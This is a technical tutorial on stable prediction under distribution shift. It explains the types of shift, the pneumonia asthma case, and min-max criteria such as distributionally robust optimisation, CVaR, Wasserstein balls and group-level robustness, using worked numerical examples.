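# Stable prediction under distribution shift: min-max criteria and conditional-distribution methods

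## What changes when a distribution shifts

Distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcome that produced a model's training data and the one that holds where people use the model. It is very common. Hospitals differ in their patients and practices, and seasons differ in their weather, so a model fitted in one hospital or season often predicts less well in another. Stable prediction aims to build a predictor that predicts well despite such shifts. One family of methods uses the min-max criterion, which chooses the predictor with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of possible distributions. Another family looks for a conditional distribution of the outcome that stays the same across settings, and predicts from that. The two sometimes give the same predictor, depending on what has changed between the distributions.

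### Loss, risk and environments

Let X stand for the inputs, Y for the outcome and f for a predictor. A loss function scores each single prediction; for numerical outcomes the usual choice is the squared error, (Y − f(X))². The *risk* of f is its expected loss under a given distribution, which for squared error is the mean squared error, or MSE. An *environment* is a setting, such as a hospital or a season, with its own joint distribution of X and Y. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, define the word as nothing more than that joint distribution. So a predictor has as many risks as there are environments:

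R_e(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from environment e.

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the standard way to train a model, chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data. It pools the rows from every training environment, so environments with more rows have more influence on the result. With squared loss, plenty of data and a flexible enough model, ERM converges to E[Y|X], the average outcome at each value of the inputs. No predictor that uses the same inputs has a lower expected loss on the pooled training distribution, but this guarantee doesn't extend to other distributions.

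### Covariate, conditional and label shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y).

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which of these factors changes. For each x, P(Y|X) gives a distribution over outcomes, not necessarily a single correct answer. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) emphasizes this because a fixed labelling function y = f(x) cannot account for label noise or for hidden variables that influence the outcome.

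**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The shift changes brightness and contrast but not which objects count as pedestrians. Covariate shift is harmless in principle, since E[Y|X] remains the best predictor wherever the inputs fall. In practice, models are too simple to match E[Y|X] everywhere, or the training data hardly cover the region where the new inputs lie, so predictions depend heavily on where the training inputs were dense.

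**Conditional shift** is a change in P(Y|X). *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021) illustrates it with a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, trained on records selected by whether patients complained of chest pain. This selection distorts the relation between the two measurements, so the model overestimates cholesterol at every level of blood pressure, and more data selected the same way would not help.

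**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of prevention that makes an infection rarer without changing how it presents in those who catch it. If 80% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people cough, a coughing person has the infection with probability 0.67 at a prevalence of 20%, but 0.30 at a prevalence of 5%. So a label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too, and the three types of shift overlap. Which factorisation is natural depends on the causal direction between X and Y. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) recommends treating P(X|Y) as fixed when Y causes X, as a disease causes its symptoms.

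The terminology is inconsistent. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "concept drift" interchangeably for a change in P(Y|X). Some writers also require that P(X) stay fixed. The broader definition is more useful because P(X) rarely stays fixed in real shifts.

Federici and colleagues also put amounts on the two parts. Let t mark whether a case belongs to the training or the test data, and let I denote mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Then

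I(X,Y; t) = I(X; t) + I(Y; t | X),

that is, the total shift is exactly the covariate shift plus the conditional shift. The second term has teeth. If error means the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true P(Y|X) and the model's version of it, then training error plus test error is at least I(Y; t | X)/(1 − α), where α is the smaller of the two shares of cases. When the conditional moves, no single model can be right in both places, and a model that fits the training conditional perfectly must take the whole of that error at test time.

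### The asthma rule

The best-known case of a harmful conditional shift comes from a large mid-1990s project to predict death from pneumonia, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the rest treated at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. (AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; random guessing scores 0.5.) But a less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

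The pattern was really in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the aggressive treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. A model that associates asthma with lower risk would recommend keeping these patients at home, without the treatment that had made them safe. The project dropped the neural networks because the team could have fixed the asthma problem but had no way of knowing what similar patterns the networks had learned. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could find the weight responsible and change it.

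An AAAS abstract on the case, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, presents this explanation as what doctors thought had "probably" happened. It adds that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek care sooner. Either way, the low mortality depends on behaviour that a new use of the model could change.

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) treats the case as a shift in admission policy. The probability of intensive care given asthma differs between the hospital data and the triage desk. Because the inputs did not include intensive care, this difference changes P(death | inputs). If the inputs had included it, the distribution of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have been the same under either policy.

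Ordinary testing does not catch this. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets (14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died) and held out 30% of the patients as a test set. Their best model, which also contained the asthma pattern, reached an AUC of 0.857 on this set. The held-out patients had gone through the same admission policy as the others, so the pattern improves the score on them.

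### Deployed models, and what local data can do

Current clinical models also perform worse than expected at new hospitals, though the reasons are harder to identify. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, trains models on data from a few hospitals and offers them to many. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled external tests of these models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. For the first version of Epic's sepsis model, they found an AUROC of 0.65, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In a single study of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

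Shift is only one possible cause of the shortfall. Patel and colleagues list differences between populations and drift over time, but also overfitting and different alert thresholds. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) add in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may well already suspect an infection. Epic responded, fairly, that the studies had mostly tested first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version in four health systems and got 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites.

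But each of those four systems had first tuned the new model on its own historical patients. This is *adaptation*, in which the developer uses data from the target environment. It is unclear how much the tuning contributed, because Epic had also changed the type of model, and Wong and colleagues could not test an untuned copy. The classic form of adaptation needs only unlabelled inputs from the target. It weights each training row by p_target(x)/p_train(x), so that the training data resemble the target data, and then fits the model as usual. This corrects for covariate shift but, as Kuang and colleagues object, it requires knowledge of the test distribution.

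Stable prediction has to work without any data from the target distribution at training time, labelled or unlabelled, perhaps because the target data will come from next year or from a hospital that has not yet bought the software. In the pneumonia case, randomising care to collect clean data would usually be unethical. Subbaswamy and colleagues call methods for this situation *proactive*. No method can guard against every conceivable distribution, so each one has to assume something about which environments are possible, and most of the disagreements in the field are about that assumption.

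### A worked example

A system with three variables is enough to show the difficulty in numbers. Let X1 be standard normal, and let

Y = X1 + e,  X2 = aY + n,

where e and n are standard normal noise, independent of each other and of X1. X1 is a cause of the outcome and X2 is an effect of it, say a test result that tracks the disease. The number a varies by environment: it gives the strength and the direction of the link between outcome and test. Everything else stays fixed.

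Suppose all the training data come from an environment with a = 1. Then X1 and X2 each equal Y up to independent noise of variance 1, and least squares, which is ERM with squared loss and a linear model, takes their average, (X1 + X2)/2. Its MSE is 0.5. In an environment with some other a, its error is

Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = [(1 − a)X1 + (2 − a)e − n]/2,

and since the three terms are independent, with X1, e and n all of variance 1,

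MSE(a) = [(1 − a)² + (2 − a)² + 1]/4.

The obvious rival ignores X2 and predicts Y with X1 alone. Its error is just e, so its MSE is 1 whatever a is.

| a | MSE of (X1 + X2)/2 | MSE of X1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

Setting MSE(a) = 1 gives a² − 3a + 1 = 0, with roots at about 0.38 and 2.62. Between these roots, the least-squares predictor has the lower error, by a factor of two at the training value. Outside them, its error is higher and grows with the square of a. In a linear simulation, Subbaswamy and colleagues also found that the unstable predictor was better on an interval around the training value and deteriorated quickly beyond it. X2 is therefore worth using if a is known to stay near 1, but not if a might change sign.

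Changing a in this system causes a conditional shift, because given both inputs, Y is normal with mean (X1 + aX2)/(1 + a²) and variance 1/(1 + a²), so P(Y|X1,X2) depends on a. It also changes P(X), because the variance of X2 is 2a² + 1. With X1 as the only input, neither P(X1) nor P(Y|X1) changes, since Y given X1 is normal with mean X1 and variance 1 in every environment. The type of a shift therefore depends partly on which variables one conditions on. Dropping X2 removes the shift here, whereas the pneumonia case would have required adding a variable.

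### Three meanings of "stable"

The literature uses the word "stable" for at least three properties, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

"Stable" can describe a distribution. Subbaswamy and colleagues call P(Y|Z), for some set of variables Z, stable if it is the same in every environment, so a stable predictor is a model of such a distribution. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) uses the same idea and leaves other notions of stability to later research. In the example, P(Y|X1) is stable but P(Y|X1,X2) is not.

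Stability can also mean that a predictor's *risk* is the same everywhere. Kuang and colleagues measure stability by the standard deviation of a predictor's error across environments, and look for a predictor with a small standard deviation and a small average error. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* trains the model to have similar risks in all the training environments.

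Finally, it can mean that the worst-case risk, which is the largest R_e(f) over the environments of concern, is low. The min-max criterion minimises this risk.

In the example, X1 alone has both of the first two properties, but a stable conditional distribution does not guarantee equal risk. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a stable predictor has constant MSE for linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the size of the noise does not depend on the inputs. Suppose we change the outcome equation to Y = X1 + X1·e, so that Y given X1 has mean X1 and variance X1². This conditional distribution is the same in every environment, and X1 is still the best possible prediction, but its MSE is the average of X1². The MSE is 1 where X1 has standard deviation 1, and 4 where X1 has standard deviation 2. The covariate shift quadruples the risk, even though X1 is the best possible prediction in both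 environments, because outcomes are noisier when X1 is further from zero.

Noise commonly differs across inputs. For example, a yes/no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.1, so the noise usually changes when p varies with the inputs. Requiring equal risk can then make predictions worse. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish a poorly fitted region from a noisy one, and so may make predictions equally bad everywhere.

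Equal risk does not imply a stable conditional either. The least-squares predictor has an MSE of 0.5 at both a = 1 and a = 2, so someone with data from only those two environments would see equal risks, but the MSE at a = −1 is 3.5. Equal risk also does not imply low risk. A predictor that always answers 0 has an MSE of 2 for every a, twice that of X1, and it is also stable in the first sense because P(Y) does not depend on a.

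A predictor can have a low worst-case risk without relying on a stable conditional distribution or having constant risk. If *a* can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5, the least-squares predictor relies on a conditional distribution that shifts, and its risk varies between 0.375 and 0.875. Its worst case is still better than the stable predictor's constant risk of 1. If the range extends down to −1, the least-squares predictor's worst-case risk rises to 3.5, while the stable predictor's risk remains 1.

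## Minimising the worst case over joint distributions

In the worked example, the least-squares predictor had the lower worst case for some ranges of *a* and X1 alone had the lower one for others. The min-max criterion asks for this range at the start. The user writes down an uncertainty set U of joint distributions and then solves

min over f of sup over Q in U of E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)].

The supremum is the maximum, or the least upper bound where no maximum exists. One can picture an adversary who sees the predictor and then picks the distribution in U on which it does worst. Training by this criterion is called *distributionally robust optimisation*, or DRO. If U holds only the training distribution, DRO reduces to ERM.

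In joint DRO, the adversary picks a joint distribution of (X, Y). It may change P(X), P(Y|X) or both, and the criterion does not weight these changes by how likely they are.

The min-max rule is older than machine learning. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory in the 1940s, treated statistics as a game against nature and studied procedures that minimise the maximum risk. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace DRO to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. For decades U usually contained every distribution with given moments. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so such sets still contain implausible distributions however much data the user has. In 2013 Ben-Tal and co-workers turned to neighbourhoods of a reference distribution,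 usually the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each of n training rows. The user can shrink the *radius* of a neighbourhood to zero. All the sets in this section are neighbourhoods of this kind; sets built from known groups or from causal models come later.

### Reweighting the training distribution

Let P be the training distribution and let w = dQ/dP be the ratio of the two densities at a point (x, y). A ratio of 2 means that Q makes the point twice as common, and w always averages 1 under P. An *f-divergence* measures how uneven these weights are:

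D(Q‖P) = E_P[φ(w)],

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. (The letter f already stands for the predictor here.) Choosing φ(w) = w log w − w + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and φ(w) = (w − 1)² gives the χ² divergence. The ball of radius r contains every Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r.

KL and χ² balls of any radius exclude distributions that put probability where P has none. When P is the empirical distribution, the balls contain only reweightings of the training rows. The adversary can make patients who are hard to predict more common, but it can't introduce a patient whose combination of values never occurred in the data.

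Suppose a predictor has these losses on ten training rows:

0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 14.

The losses have mean 4 and standard deviation 4. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst case over a χ² ball is at most the mean plus √r times the standard deviation. For r = 0.25 the bound is 6, and the adversary attains it by giving weight 2.25 to the row with loss 14 and weight 0.5 to the row with loss 0. The bound is exact as long as no weight has to be negative, which here means up to r = 1. So χ² DRO with a small radius is close to ERM plus a penalty on the standard deviation of the losses. For bounded losses, other smooth f-divergences have the same leading term up to a constant factor; for the KL divergence it is √(2r) times the standard deviation. The worst case is also easier to minimise than the mean plus a direct penalty on the standard deviation, because it stays convex whenever the loss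 is convex in the model's parameters.

The choice of divergence determines which environments the adversary can reach. In the worked example, let P be the training environment, with a = 1, and Q an environment with some other a. Only the distribution of X2 given Y differs, and the KL divergence is (a − 1)², so a KL ball of radius 4 reaches down to a = −1. The χ² divergence is infinite for a ≤ 0.5 and for a ≥ 1.5, so no χ² ball of finite radius contains those environments. It is infinite because Q makes some extreme pairs of X2 and Y far more common than P does, and the χ² divergence squares that ratio.

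### The worst subpopulation

A more readable set consists of subpopulations. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, write it for joint distributions as the set of all Q for which

P = βQ + (1 − β)Q′ for some β ≥ α and some distribution Q′.

Q then describes a group that makes up at least a share α of the training population. Equivalently, w never exceeds 1/α. The group need not be named, and it can be defined by the outcome as well as the inputs. For example, it could be the patients whose death the model failed to predict, if they make up at least that share. The set excludes smaller groups and, less obviously, many slight shifts. In the worked example, it excludes every environment with a ≠ 1 because the density ratio has no upper bound. No subgroup of the population with a = 1, however small, has exactly the distribution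 of the environment with a = 1.1.

The adversary's problem has a simple solution. Write L for the loss and (t)+ for t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. Since w averages 1, any number η satisfies

E_P[wL] = η + E_P[w(L − η)] ≤ η + E_P[(L − η)+]/α.

The inequality holds because w is at most 1/α, and rows with L below η can only lower the total. Now let η be the threshold that a share α of the losses exceeds, and set w = 1/α above the threshold and 0 below it. The two sides become equal, so

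sup over Q of E_Q[L] = inf over η of { E_P[(L − η)+]/α + η }.

This quantity is the average loss over the share α of the population with the highest losses. In finance it has long been called *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. When several losses tie at the threshold, some of them get a fractional weight.

For the ten losses and α = 0.3, the worst three rows have losses 5, 8 and 14, with an average of 9. The formula gives the same answer without sorting the rows:

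| η | Average of (L − η)+ | Divided by 0.3, plus η |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 10 |

Any η between 4 and 5 attains the minimum. At α = 1 the CVaR is the mean loss, 4, and at α = 0.1 it is the largest loss, 14.

The formula turns the min-max problem into a single minimisation jointly over the predictor and η, which is convex if the loss is convex. In effect, the model trains on the rows it currently predicts worst. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive similar formulas for a family of f-divergences, with a power of the excess (L − η)+ in place of the excess itself.

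They also consider a population that mixes several groups, each with its own linear relation between X and Y, where nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. At α = 1, minimising CVaR gives ordinary least squares. As α goes to 0, under some regularity conditions, the solution approaches the predictor with the lowest worst-group risk, without using group labels. This result assumes an infinite population. With n training rows, setting α to 1/n means minimising the largest loss on any single row.

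### Moving data points

A Wasserstein ball includes distributions that put probability on new points. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P into Q. A ball of radius 0.1 contains distributions in which every row has moved by 0.1, as well as distributions in which 1% of the rows have moved by 10. But it excludes some mild reweightings that a subpopulation set allows. If two clusters of patients lie 100 units apart, making one cluster more common by one percentage point produces a distribution at distance 1, which is outside the ball.

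The user has to choose how to measure distance and whether outcomes can move too. A common choice makes the distance infinite whenever Y changes. Moving a row's inputs while its outcome stays fixed changes P(Y|X) as well as P(X), so the adversary isn't limited to covariate shift.

Suppose the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, so that K is its steepest slope. Carrying probability over a distance d raises its loss by at most Kd, and the average distance is at most r, so

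sup over Q of E_Q[L] ≤ E_P[L] + rK.

Kuhn and colleagues show that the two sides are equal if the loss is a convex function of the data point and points can move anywhere. For a linear model with absolute error and fixed outcomes, K is the size of the coefficient vector, so the adversary's only effect is to add a penalty on large coefficients, of the kind statisticians already used against overfitting. For squared error, the slope grows with the error. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) finds that a small radius r then adds about 2r times the size of the coefficients times the mean absolute error.

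This penalty does not distinguish unstable inputs from stable ones. In the worked example, the least-squares coefficient vector is (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71, while the predictor that uses X1 alone has coefficients (1, 0), with length 1. Least squares also has smaller training errors. Guarding against small movements of the data in all directions therefore favours least squares, which relies on X2.

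### The argument for the criterion

The argument for the min-max predictor has three premises. The first is that the target distribution lies in U. A predictor's risk on the target is then at most its worst-case risk over U, and the min-max predictor has the lowest worst-case risk of any predictor. The second is that U is not much larger than it needs to be, since otherwise the bound is not very informative. The third is that the user cares about the worst case.

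We cannot confirm from one environment's training data that the target lies in U. If a new scanner produces values outside the old range, the target lies outside every KL ball. However, joint DRO does cover the asthma shift in principle. Giving more weight to the asthma patients who died in the pneumonia data produces a distribution in which asthma is dangerous, and a large enough f-divergence ball contains that distribution.

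It covers a great deal else, though, and here I think the argument is weakest.

A ball that admits heavier weights on asthma patients who died also admits every other reweighting of the same size. Duchi and Namkoong prove that if X and Y are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the least-squares solution is the min-max linear predictor under squared loss for every f-divergence and every radius. The worked example meets these conditions. In a KL ball of radius 4, which is just large enough to include a = −1, the worst-case shift multiplies the error variance of either predictor by about 11.4. The worst-case MSE is 5.7 for least squares and 11.4 for X1 alone, so least squares is the min-max choice. At a = −1, however, least squares has an MSE of 3.5 and X1 has an MSE of 1.

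The guarantee holds, since 3.5 is below 5.7. But the ball also contains distributions in which the noise e is far larger, and these determine the ranking even if there was no reason to expect them. The ranking reverses if we consider only the environments with *a* between −1 and 3. An oversized set can therefore make the criterion protect against the wrong shift, in addition to making it pessimistic.

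Something similar happens in classification. If each prediction scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong, the error rate in the worst subpopulation of share α is the ordinary error rate divided by α, capped at 1. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate therefore also has the lowest worst-case error rate. Hanselle and colleagues credit Hu and co-workers (2018) with showing more generally that DRO over an unstructured f-divergence ball reduces to ERM under classification losses. The adversary can also fill its subpopulation with rows whose labels are merely noisy. Letting it select rows only by their inputs reduces this problem.

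The last premise concerns values. In Ellsberg's thought experiment, many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls rather than one with unknown proportions. Gilboa and Schmeidler built a theory of max-min expected utility on such preferences in 1989. Kuhn and colleagues cite this work in support of DRO, along with brain imaging and a study of rhesus macaques. This evidence describes how people and macaques choose, but it doesn't show that a hospital should choose the same way. A hospital that can put rough probabilities on its possible future environments may reasonably prefer to minimise average risk across them. Minimising the worst case is easier to justify where one failure would be intolerable, or where nobody can defend any such probabilities.

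Optimising for the worst case can increase average loss when the distribution does not shift, as a simulation by Duchi and Namkoong shows. They trained linear classifiers on 100 points and then rotated the true boundary between the classes. Without rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss. Under large rotations the order reversed, and the most robust DRO model did best. They note that DRO is not generally guaranteed to beat ERM on shifts other than the worst one.

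### Choosing the radius

The radius is hard to choose for an expected shift, since few people could say whether the next hospital's distribution lies at a KL divergence of 0.1 or 2 from the last one's. Much of the theory instead chooses the radius to allow for sampling error. U then only has to contain the distribution that generated the training data, and the radius shrinks as the data grow. Duchi and Namkoong distinguish an f-divergence radius of ρ/n, for use when no shift is expected, from a fixed radius ρ, for use when one is.

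Even the easier purpose can require a lot of data. For Wasserstein balls in d > 2 dimensions, the classic guarantee needs a radius of order n^(−1/d), so halving the radius in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data. Later work reduced the radius to order 1/√n by assuming extra structure or by weakening the requirements on what the ball must contain.

Several papers refine this kind of calibration. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) looks for the smallest radius that contains the data-generating distribution with a chosen confidence, for every distribution in a given class. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) splits the radius into one part for the error left after calibration and another for approximating a distribution by a finite sample. Both parts vanish as the samples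 grow. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) learns a radius that varies with current conditions, as a high quantile of the forecast error. A user can apply these methods to gauge how far the estimated distribution may be from the one that generated the data. They don't measure the distance to a new environment, and if the radius shrinks to zero, the min-max criterion reduces to ERM.

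Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of a fixed radius an open question and offer two heuristics. One sorts the training rows by outcome into five equal groups, holds out 20% of each, and picks the radius and divergence whose model does best on its worst held-out group. The other tunes the radius and divergence on a small extra dataset from a group known to be harder than average. In their simulations, both heuristics gave good worst-group performance with a moderate loss in average performance. Both use variation within the available data to approximate the future shift. This is reasonable if the next hospital differs from the current one roughly as the current one's patients differ from one another, but there is often no way to check this.

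### Fixing the acceptable loss instead

One can also turn the question round. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, ask the user for the highest acceptable loss y and then measure the smallest shift that reaches it:

I(y) = inf over Q of D_KL(Q‖P), subject to E_Q[L] ≥ y.

They call this number the *stability* of a system, which adds a fourth meaning to the word. It is used only to evaluate models that are already trained. They argue that analysts and engineers can more easily say how much prediction error or financial loss they would tolerate than specify a divergence. They compare this reasoning to the debate over smoking and lung cancer, where the link stood because an unmeasured cause would have needed an unrealistically strong effect to explain it away.

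The computation needs a search over only one number, λ:

I(y) = sup over λ of { λy − log E_P[exp(λL)] }.

The worst-case distribution weights each row in proportion to exp(λL), where L is the row's loss. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a shift with a KL divergence of 1 − log 2, about 0.31, can double the average loss.

Estimation is hard when the threshold y is extreme, because the estimate then depends on the few largest losses in the sample. For losses with tails like those of a gamma distribution, Namkoong and colleagues show that the error of even the best possible estimator shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2) when y is at most twice the mean loss m, and like n^(−m/y) when y is larger. At four times the mean, the error shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

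This measure also has the same problem with oversized sets. In the worked example, suppose the highest acceptable MSE is 2. The smallest harmful KL shift is then 0.81 for least squares and 0.15 for X1 alone, which makes least squares look more than five times as stable. But least squares reaches an MSE of 2 at *a* = −0.3, while changing *a* does not affect the MSE of X1 alone. Namkoong and colleagues offer a remedy by allowing L to be the expected error given a chosen set of variables, so that only the distribution of those variables shifts, but the user must still know which variables to choose.

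KL shifts only reweight data points. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also lets them move, with separate penalties for moving a row's inputs and for changing its weight. If the penalty on movement is infinite, the measure reduces to the one based on reweighting. If both penalties are finite, the most damaging distribution shifts each row towards higher loss until the penalty for moving further outweighs the gain in loss, then gives more weight to the rows that have become worst. For a classifier scored by its error rate, each row either stays where it is or moves just far enough to be misclassified.

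*Robust satisficing*, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, brings an acceptable loss into training. The user sets a reference loss τ, which exceeds the lowest achievable training loss by a tolerance ε. The method then looks for the predictor with the smallest number k such that

E_Q[L] ≤ τ + k · d(Q, P) for every distribution Q,

where d is the Wasserstein distance and P is the empirical distribution. There is no boundary beyond which protection stops; the loss may exceed τ anywhere, but only in proportion to the distance. A larger tolerance usually buys a smaller k. The change from DRO is smaller than it sounds, however. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, cite a result from 2025 that for convex problems the two methods trace out the same family of solutions, so that each τ matches some radius. What differs is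 the number that the user has to supply.

### When robust training beats ERM on a shifted target

Most guarantees for DRO concern either the training distribution or the worst distribution in the ball. Li and colleagues bound the *regret* on a particular target, which is closer to what users want. Regret is a predictor's risk on the target minus the lowest risk achievable there. Let d be the Wasserstein distance between source and target, and let K again be the steepest slope of the loss. Each method's regret is at most the sum of the two terms in its row below, a difference between the best achievable risks in the two environments, and an error that shrinks like 1/√n.

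| Method | Cost of the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | K · d | 0 |
| DRO with radius r | K · (d − r), or 0 if r ≥ d | Rise in the source-optimal predictor's worst-case loss over the ball |
| Robust satisficing | k · d, with k ≤ K | ε |

The cost of robustness for DRO is at most K · r. Ignoring sampling error, the bound for DRO is therefore no higher than the bound for ERM as long as the radius does not exceed the true distance, and it is lower if the worst-case loss rises by less than K per unit of radius. Past the true distance, a larger radius adds no protection, and the cost of robustness can keep growing. The bound for robust satisficing is lower than the bound for ERM when ε is smaller than (K − k) · d, so it is no improvement when the shift is too small relative to the tolerance.

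These are upper bounds on regret, so a method with a smaller bound does not necessarily have a smaller loss. In an example from the same paper, the decision is a number x between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and every source observation has z = 1. ERM chooses x = 1. The worst-case loss over a ball of radius r is 1 − x + rx, which is also lowest at x = 1 for every r below 1, so DRO makes the same decision as ERM and has the same loss on every target. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 chooses x = 0.4. If z moves to 2, its loss is 0.2 and that of ERM is 1. ERM has the smaller loss if z stays at 1 (0 versus 0.6) or falls to 0.5 (0.5 versus 0.8).

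Which robust method has the better bound depends on what the user knows about the shift. If the size is known but the direction is not, Li and colleagues set the radius to that size, and DRO has the better bound because the ball then covers the target. If the direction is known and the size is a guess, robust satisficing can have the tighter bound when the guess is far too low. For instance, when k is half of K, the condition on the shift term is that the guessed distance is at most half the true one. When the guess is right or too high, the comparison is undecided, because DRO covers the target but also guards against shifts in irrelevant directions. Li and colleagues offer no rule for setting either number when the user knows nothing about the shift beyond the training sample, and they cite earlier work showing that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible.

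## Limiting the adversary to the inputs

An adversary that can freely reweight pairs of inputs and outcomes can make noise look like a hard subpopulation. Suppose 80% of cases are type A and 20% are type B, and the inputs reveal only the type. A classifier errs on 25% of type A and 50% of type B, so its average error is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the adversary has to choose a subpopulation by its inputs, the worst 20% of the population is type B, with an error of 0.5. If it can choose pairs, it can fill that 20% entirely with misclassified cases, since they make up 30% of the population, and the worst-case error is 1.

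Two thirds of these errors are in type A, the easier type, and the inputs don't distinguish them from the type A cases that the classifier got right. A new hospital may well see more patients of type B, but it is very unlikely to receive exactly the patients whose outcomes happened to differ from the classifier's predictions.

### Robust training that returns the ordinary classifier

For classification, this freedom can remove the point of robust training altogether. In the worst subpopulation of pairs, the error is just the ordinary error divided by α, as the previous section noted. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove a similar result for f-divergence balls of any radius. With 0-1 loss, every case has a loss of 0 or 1, so the adversary does best by giving one weight to all the errors and a smaller one to all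 the correct cases. The worst-case error then depends only on the training error R, whichever cases the classifier gets wrong. For a χ² ball of radius r, it is

R + √(r R(1 − R)),

until this reaches 1 at R = 1/(1 + r). It increases with R up to that point, so the classifier with the lowest training error also has the lowest worst-case error.

The result has one exception, when a classifier's worst-case error is already 1. Every classifier with an equal or higher training error then also has a worst-case error of 1, so the criterion cannot rank these classifiers. The result holds for both the true training distribution and a finite sample.

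Developers train classifiers on a smoother *surrogate loss*, such as the logistic loss, because the 0-1 loss is hard to minimise. A second theorem covers this case under strong conditions. The function φ that defines the divergence must be differentiable, the model class must contain all measurable functions, and the learner must know the true distribution. The surrogate's minimiser must pick the most probable class, and the surrogate must either depend only on the product of score and label or treat all classes alike. The logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses qualify. Under these conditions, every DRO solution makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution wherever the worst-case distribution has probability mass. At least one solution also does so wherever the training distribution has probability mass.

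Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result for finite data and a limited model class. If the model outputs a single score and the loss is differentiable, any point where DRO training can stop is also a point where ERM with some steeper loss can stop. A linear classifier trained on the steeper loss may still have a different boundary from one trained on the logistic loss. But under a mild condition that always holds for the KL divergence, the steeper loss is just another surrogate for the training error, and one more sensitive to outliers. In regression, by contrast, training and testing use the same loss, so DRO may give real robustness in that loss, although outliers remain a problem.

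Their remedy is to let the adversary change only the shares of user-specified groups, while the distribution of (X, Y) within each group stays fixed. The groups might be classes, subcategories of a class, or the places and times of data collection. For a small χ² radius r, the worst-case error is the average error plus √r times the standard deviation of the error across groups.

This can change which classifier has the lower worst-case error. Suppose the groups are types A and B, with other inputs now varying within each type, and compare the classifier above with a rival that errs on 32% of each type. At r = 0.5, if the adversary reweights pairs, the worst-case error is 0.62 for the first classifier and 0.65 for the rival. If the adversary reweights groups, the errors are 0.37 and 0.32, so the rival does better.

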